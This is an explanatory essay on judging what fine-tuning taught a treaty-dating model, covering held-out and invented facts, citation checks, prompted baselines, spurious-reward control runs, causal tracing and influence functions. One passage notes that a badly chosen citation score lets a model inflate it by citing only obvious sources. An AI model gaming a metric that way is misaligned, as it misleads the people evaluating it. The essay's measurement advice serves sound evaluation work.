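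These results may be too pessimistic for the historian. Many of the edits were false and contradicted the model's other knowledge, whereas a true correction agrees with much of it. Because of that agreement, the model may have answered an inference question correctly even before the correction, so only questions that the original model got wrong can show that the correction spread. Whether it spreads may also depend on how the model represents the facts. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates success on such tests to how similar the gradients are for the edited fact and the related one.

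### New treaties, old samples and invented facts

Testing the model on new treaties separates what it learned about the 500 treaties used in training from what it learned in general. The two sets must be equally difficult and must not overlap. For example, a question about the treaty that moved the dividing line of 1493 would overlap with a question about Tordesillas, because they are the same treaty. The safest method is to draw both sets at random from one list before training. With search off, a higher score on new treaties doesn't prove that the model follows the historian's rule, because training may have improved its recall in general, as it did for trivia questions.

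For each date that the trained model gets right from memory, the developer can sample the original model many times and compare how often it gives the right year with how often it gives nearby years. A single correct answer among many samples proves little, because years are easy to guess. But if the right year is 1494, and the original model wrote it thirty times and wrote 1491, 1495 and 1496 once or twice each, it probably had some memory of the date.

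Invented facts avoid this uncertainty because no pretraining text can contain them. The historian could add 50 invented treaties to her list and put matching documents in the search collection. If the trained model can later date them without search more accurately than by guessing, it learned the dates during training. She could also put other invented treaties only in the search collection, to test whether the model finds and reads their texts, since it could not date them from memory. Realistic invented names can damage what a model knows about real places, and strange ones may be unusually easy to tell apart, so the results may not exactly match those for real treaties.

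### Search and citations

Turning the search tool off shows what the model can produce from its weights. But the model wasn't trained to work without search, so it may try to call the missing tool or refuse to answer. A lower score may then reflect the unfamiliar setup rather than missing knowledge, so the developer should count refusals separately from wrong years. With search on, both models should search the same saved collection of pages. Otherwise a new web page, perhaps one by the historian herself, could help only the model tested later.

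To test citations, someone has to open each cited page and check that it exists, is the treaty's text and gives the year. The score should be the share of all questions for which the model gives a citation that passes all three checks. If the score is instead the share of given citations that pass, a model can raise it by citing only when the source is obvious.

A model can remember a date and then add a correct citation to it. To check whether the model used the source, the developer can change the year in a copy of the treaty to 1496 and ask again. If the answer becomes 1496, the model took the date from the page. An answer of 1494 is harder to interpret, because a good model might notice that the altered page conflicts with other sources.

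### The same form for every answer

If the historian prefers the trained model's answers, it may be because they are shorter. To control for this, evaluators can rewrite both models' answers to the same length and layout, then have her compare them without knowing which model wrote each.

A language model will usually do the rewriting, and it may correct a wrong date or drop a true claim, so someone has to compare the claims before and after. Cutting a long answer to sixty words may also remove useful content, so it is better to expand the shorter answer and trim the longer one to a length in between. Checking the year requires no rewriting, because a program can extract it and compare it with the answer key.

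### Asking the original model

Before concluding that the training taught the model something new, the developer should ask the original model to do the same thing: "Find the text of the treaty, cite it, and answer in under sixty words." If the original model then does as well as the trained one, the training has made the model do by default what it could already do when asked. This is useful because users no longer have to ask, but the model has not gained new knowledge.

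The original model needs a good prompt, because a poor one makes training look better than it is. The developer should choose the prompt using questions separate from the test and then keep it fixed. In a critique of published results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few examples or asked to think step by step, which requires no training.

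Prompts can have large effects for no obvious reason. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that many researchers have used to study reinforcement learning, by 19.4% compared with its default prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat format considerably lowered the same model's score before training. Much of the model's apparent gain from training only made up for that drop.

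### Control runs

The developer can't use a prompt to find out what training does to a model whatever marks it gets. That takes control runs with the same questions and number of steps but different rewards. One control could reward only short answers with a citation, regardless of the year. Another could give marks at random.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards sometimes appear to teach a model a great deal, though they should teach it nothing. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

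| What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (random marks) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Without the control, a researcher could have credited the whole 29.1 points to correct marking. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong marks, and some got worse. Even for the Qwen model, correct marks had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data.

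Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random marks raised the share containing code to 95.6%. If both success rates had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no such useful habit, by 21.6 points.

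### Why random marks can help

The explanation for the gain is still disputed. Random marks push the model in no particular direction on average, but Shao and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Clipping stops training from pushing up a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, usually 20%, from its value when the model wrote the rollouts. A token at 80% can therefore rise to 96%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This could favour whatever the model already tends to write. When the team removed clipping, the gain did not reliably appear.

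Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and often saw improvement without clipping. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary update. The calculation does not rule out clipping as the cause of improvement, because under random marks the ordinary updates largely cancel out, while a small bias in one direction can accumulate. Their runs without clipping are better evidence against that explanation. They also saw gains in a strong Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and suggest that random marks do less harm to models that are usually right. But under their formula, random marks remove all of the useful signal on average, so the formula can explain why a strong model suffers less but not why it improves.

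Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that test questions were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none from a newer set of problems. The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct marks produced steady gains on them, while random marks made training unstable and reversed marks quickly damaged the model.

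Other experiments suggest that both the algorithm and the starting model matter. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues report that simpler reinforcement learning methods left scores flat under random marks, whereas GRPO and PPO could move them considerably in either direction. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of an OLMo-2 model the same rollouts and the same random marks, and one gained more than the other. The same number of right answers happened to earn a point in both cases, so that number can't explain the difference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, regards the question as open and warns that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful.

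The practical advice for the historian is the same whatever the cause. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such control runs and tests on several families of models. One control run is not enough, since random marks can move a score up or down by chance. Subtracting the control's gain from the full gain is only a rough guide, because models with similar scores may have learned different things. With correct marks, Qwen's use of code first rose, then fell as its reasoning in words improved.

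### Working through a set of scores

Suppose the developer tests the treaty model on the 500 reviewed treaties and 500 new ones, and gets these hypothetical results. The format-only run rewarded short answers with a citation of any kind.

| Score | Original | Original with prompt | Format-only run | Historian's checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right year, reviewed treaties, search on | 62% | 78% | 74% | 90% |
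| Right year, new treaties, search on | 62% | 78% | 74% | 85% |
| Cited treaty text gives the year, reviewed treaties | 30% | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| Cited treaty text gives the year, new treaties | 30% | 58% | 36% | 72% |
| Right year, reviewed treaties reworded, search off | 40% | 40% | 41% | 52% |
| Right treaty for a date, reviewed treaties, search off | 22% | 22% | 22% | 25% |
| Right year, new treaties, search off | 40% | 40% | 41% | 43% |

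Three runs with random marks stayed within two points of the original on every row.

Citations changed the most. On new treaties, the share with a genuine supporting text rose by 42 points, almost as much as on the reviewed ones. The model must have learned a general habit of finding the treaty, and little that was specific to the 500. A suitable prompt produces two thirds of the rise (28 points) in the original model. The format-only run hardly improved this score, so the historian's criterion about the treaty's text mattered.

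With search off, the trained model gained 12 points on the reviewed treaties and 3 on new ones. To see whether chance could produce this difference, the developer counts the questions that changed. If $u$ answers out of $n$ went from wrong to right and $d$ went from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u+d-\frac{(u-d)^2}{n}}.$$

On the reviewed treaties, 70 answers went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, a gain of 12 points with a margin of about ±3.3 (1.96 standard errors). On the new ones, 45 became right and 30 became wrong, a gain of 3 ± 3.4 points, so the true gain could be zero. The difference between the two gains is 9 points, give or take 5, so training let the model recall roughly 45 more of the 500 dates. The small gain on reversed questions suggests that the model can recall most of these only when the question is asked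 in the original direction.

The original model's samples already contained the right year clearly more often than neighbouring years for 50 of the 70 corrected questions. Most of the improvement was therefore better recall, and at most about 20 of the dates could be new to the model.

The historian preferred the trained model's answers in 80% of pairs, but in only 65% when both answers in a pair had the same form. Her preference fell from 30 points above an even split to 15, so about half of it came from presentation.

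The diagnosis is that the model mainly learned to look up treaties. It also learned to write in a form the expert liked and to recall a few more dates. If the developer wanted the model to know the dates without a search tool, the training mostly failed, even though the score on the original task rose from 62% to 90%.

### Looking for the fact in the weights

It would be convenient to skip these tests and look for 1494 inside the model. Causal tracing is a common method for locating a fact. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records its internal states. The researcher then runs the prompt again with random noise added to the name, so that the model loses track of the subject, and copies one recorded state $v$ into this second run. The effect is the probability that returns to the right answer $o$:

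$$\text{effect} = p(o \mid \text{noisy prompt},\, v) - p(o \mid \text{noisy prompt}).$$

In this example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring the states in some layers brings back most of that probability, those states carry the information needed to predict "Seattle".

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where tracing locates a fact are not reliably the best ones to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact at different layers. At the layer that ROME normally edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to replace (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers, the tracing effect had almost no relationship with how easily a fact could be replaced.

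The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results explained another 0.1%. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time in every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the results were similar with other models, editing methods and measures of success. Even in a version of the task designed to resemble tracing, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing results did.

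So an edit in one part of a model can override a fact that passes through another part. If training changes a layer known for storing facts, that doesn't prove it stored the historian's correction there. The change might alter how the model retrieves an old fact, or how it uses that fact afterwards.

Comparing the model before and after training is more useful. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, copied internal states from a Qwen model trained with wrong or random marks into the original model. States from the middle layers, up to about layer 20, restored many of the trained model's correct answers. The team concludes that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of memorised solutions. However, they counted every question that went from wrong to right as memorised, though some may have improved for another reason. Their evidence is stronger where they add a separate check,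 such as asking the model to complete a test problem from its first part. Researchers need this kind of behavioural test before they can say what the weights in a particular layer do.

### Tracing an answer to its training examples

The developer may also want to know which of the 500 reviews taught the model to answer 1494. The direct method is to train again without the Tordesillas review and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every review would take 500 runs, but ten runs that each leave out a different 50 reviews would cover them all. For each treaty, one of the ten models will have trained without its review, and that model is also a good control for the recall test.

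This is impossible for pretraining, with its trillions of tokens, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. The influence of a training example $z$ on an answer $z'$ is

$$I(z,z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $H$ describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. The score is high if learning $z$ moved the weights in a direction that also makes $z'$ more likely. Computing $H$ exactly is out of the question for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

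To test methods that trace a model's output to its training examples, researchers need cases where they already know which examples were responsible. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) creates such cases by fine-tuning a model on new facts until it has memorised them. A good method should then give a high rank to the sentence that taught the model each fact.

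In real pretraining data, the highest-ranked texts often don't state the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) traced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers through 160 billion tokens of that data. Its method was best at finding texts that changed the model's predictions, but ordinary keyword search was better at finding texts that contained the fact. In larger models with more training, the texts that changed predictions were more likely to contain the fact. A text about another treaty might make 1494 more likely by teaching the model how such sentences end, or which years are common for treaties.

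In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores by retraining small models. They removed all sentences with a certain fact or grammatical pattern from the training data, confirmed that the models no longer learned it, and checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern, and the results varied with the method and model size.

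The formula assumes that the model was trained to a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. Two training runs on the same data can also differ by more than the effect of one example. And if ten documents give the date of the treaty, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each gets a low score although together they taught the model the date. Similarly, if the pretraining data already contained 1494, removing the historian's review may restore the wrong answer. That would show that the review made the difference, but not that the model first learned the date from it.
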